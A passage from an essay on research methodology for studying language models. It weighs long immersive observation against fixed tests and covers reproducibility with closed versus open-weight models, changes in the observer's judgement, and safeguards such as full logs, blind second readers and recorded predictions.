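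No prompt is completely neutral, and even an exam question leads a model towards a certain kind of answer. But a fixed question leads the model in the same way every time, and critics can easily inspect a single paragraph. It is much harder to find every leading message in a conversation that lasted for weeks, even if the observer publishes all of it.

#### Findings that others cannot repeat

To check a finding about a model, other researchers need the same model. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, distinguish between closed models, which take in text and return text while the company hides everything in between, and open-weight models, which researchers can download and run themselves. They identify three problems with closed models:

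- **Versions change.** In 2023, OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between March and June, and their performance on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by as much as 60%. Nobody outside the company can investigate this further for GPT-3.5, because both versions are no longer available.
- **The model is only one part of the product.** The product may also include hidden instructions, filters, a search engine or a calculator. If it is good at arithmetic, an observer cannot tell whether to credit the model or the calculator.
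- **Companies withhold information.** Closed models rarely reveal how likely they considered other continuations. Suppose a camper without a pillow stuffs an old sweater with something. It is useful to know whether a model considers "leaves" more likely than "water", even if it would write neither. Loom also needs such probabilities to decide where to branch.

Some products also adapt to each user based on past conversations. This is a particular problem for immersive observers, because after months of use, their version may behave differently from other users' versions.

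Michaelov and colleagues conclude that closed models are good enough for showing that a system can do something (an existence proof), but generally not for reliable evaluation or comparison. By this standard, one genuine transcript is enough to show that a closed product once named the author of an anonymous text, but not that it tends to do so.

These problems affect fixed tests too, so they alone don't justify preferring tests to observation. Avoiding closed models would also mean ignoring the systems that most people use. Michaelov and colleagues accept that closed models are often the right choice for research on how AI affects people. Still, several groups can run the same fixed test on the same day, before a company changes the model, whereas they cannot all repeat two months of conversation.

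#### Changes in the observer

Immersive research uses the observer's judgement as its measuring instrument. If long exposure changes that judgement, later impressions are not comparable with earlier ones.

gwern, in *GPT-3 Semantic Derealization*, describes such a change. After a week with GPT-3 in 2020, gwern read people's comments and no longer saw descriptions of the world, only prompts that might have produced them. Part of this resembled semantic satiation, in which a word seems to lose its meaning after many repetitions. According to gwern, the effect gets worse as models improve.

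But long exposure may also make an observer more perceptive. gwern noticed that ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024 kept steering poems towards rhyme, even those that were not supposed to rhyme, and was bothered that so many people overlooked this kind of steering. Researchers could find out whether experienced readers are more perceptive or just more suspicious by asking them to sort a mixture of texts. Here is an invented example with 100 texts by people and 100 by models:

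| Reader | Model texts identified as such | Human texts mistaken for model texts | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reader | 50 | 10 | 140 of 200 |
| Experienced reader who is only more suspicious | 80 | 40 | 140 of 200 |
| Experienced reader who is more perceptive | 80 | 10 | 170 of 200 |

Without the human texts, the two experienced readers would look equally good.

### What each safeguard repairs

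Observers can protect themselves against most of these errors, but no single safeguard deals with all of them.

| Safeguard | What it repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs | Selective memory and reporting, because readers can count the dull samples | The observer still chose the prompts |
| A stated sampling rule | Searching until something striking appears | The rule may cover the wrong contexts |
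| A second reader who does not know the hypothesis | Motives that the observer reads into the text, and changes in the observer's judgement | Both readers may share the same human assumptions |
| Predictions recorded in advance | Explanations that the observer fits to the results afterwards | A correct prediction may have another cause |
| Fresh contexts | Leading by earlier messages | Some behaviour may appear only in long conversations |
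| Open weights | Models that change or disappear | The results may not apply to commercial products |

A sampling rule might require the observer to generate 20 continuations for each of 30 prompts, then read and count all 600. The observer has to choose the prompts before seeing any of these continuations.

A second reader is less useful if both readers apply the same label to almost everything. If each labels 90% of transcripts "cautious", they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them by chance, so 85% agreement means very little. A better test mixes transcripts in which the hypothesis predicts the behaviour with an equal number in which it does not, and hides which are which. If the second reader then sorts 31 of 40 correctly, luck is unlikely to be the reason, because a reader who guessed would do that well in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts.

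Predictions are important because a long conversation contains so much material that some of it will fit almost any theory. A useful prediction is specific enough to check easily, such as "the model will apologise in more than half of 50 new conversations", because a vague one like "the model will seem uneasy" is hard to contradict.

If a behaviour disappears in a fresh context, the observer may have led the model into it, or the behaviour may need a long conversation. To tell which, someone who doesn't know the observer's theory could have an equally long conversation with the model about something else, and the observer could ask the original question at the end.

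Open weights allow exact comparisons only if researchers record what they used. Michaelov and colleagues recommend that researchers note when and where they downloaded the model, keep a copy if possible, and report the hardware, software and code, because these can also affect the output. With a closed model, researchers can at least report the approximate version and the date. This helps others judge when not to expect the same behaviour, though it doesn't make the result repeatable.

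Applying every safeguard from the first day would defeat the purpose of immersion, since an observer limited to 600 planned samples cannot follow up on a strange one. Full logs are easy to keep and don't restrict the observer, so the observer should keep them from the start. The other safeguards can wait until the observer has a claim to test.

### Whether observation should replace tests or come before them

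People who recommend immersion could be making either of two claims. The replacement claim is that immersion should replace fixed tests because it gives a better understanding of models. The sequence claim is that immersion should supply hypotheses, which researchers then check with controlled tests.

Larissa Schiavo holds the sequence claim. In a passage that *Naturalism in the study of LLMs* quotes, she says research has more or less followed this sequence over the past two years. Early work treated models' self-reports cautiously and proposed ways to check them, and later work added interviews, interventions and studies of the network. The 2023 field-study programme also reflects the sequence claim, since its last stage is an experiment on many cases. Asterisk calls for researchers to pay models long and sympathetic attention, but the scientists it praises tested their explanations of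 animal behaviour.

None of these writers defends the replacement claim. nostalgebraist comes close to its negative half by calling evaluation through prompts "epistemically bad", but wanted to use trained elicitation instead. nostalgebraist also criticised people who judged a model by whether its samples "feel smart" or "sound human", because such judgements are subjective and prone to bias. This criticism is notable because nostalgebraist had read tens of thousands of samples and made a forecast, based partly on that reading, that was wrong in some respects.

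The reader who brought up the gorillas accepts one premise of the replacement claim, that some kinds of knowledge come only from talking to a model as if there might be someone there. But the reader also thinks this knowledge is easy to get wrong and should be treated with a lot of scepticism by default, so this is not an argument for giving up tests.

Hagendorff and colleagues argue that experiments with language can enhance or replace the simpler methods of ethology, because researchers can question a model in ordinary language. They prefer experiments that start from a hypothesis, in which a subject with a certain ability should behave differently from one without it. But researchers have to think of an ability before they can test for it this way, and Hagendorff and colleagues themselves say that developers neither engineered the abilities of large models on purpose nor know directly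 what they are.

Fixed tests go out of date, leak into training data, and can be recognisable as tests. These problems are the best case for replacing tests with immersive observation, but they are reasons to keep making new tests, and reading alone cannot answer many of the questions that tests are for. Suppose one model makes a certain mistake in 1 of 200 samples and another makes it in 1 of 100. A researcher would need roughly 4,700 samples from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Few people could read that many attentively, and anyone who did would need a fixed rule for what counts as the mistake, which is already an assumed specification.

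The claim that observations should be followed by tests is more plausible, but some observations don't need a later test. If a model writes a correct proof of an open problem, mathematicians can check the proof itself. A developer also has a reason to act when its model gives one user dangerous instructions, even before anyone knows how often this happens.

Observation can also come after a test, when researchers have to observe the subject to understand a puzzling result. The gibbons failed a test, people who knew how gibbons live saw why, and a better test showed that the gibbons could use tools.
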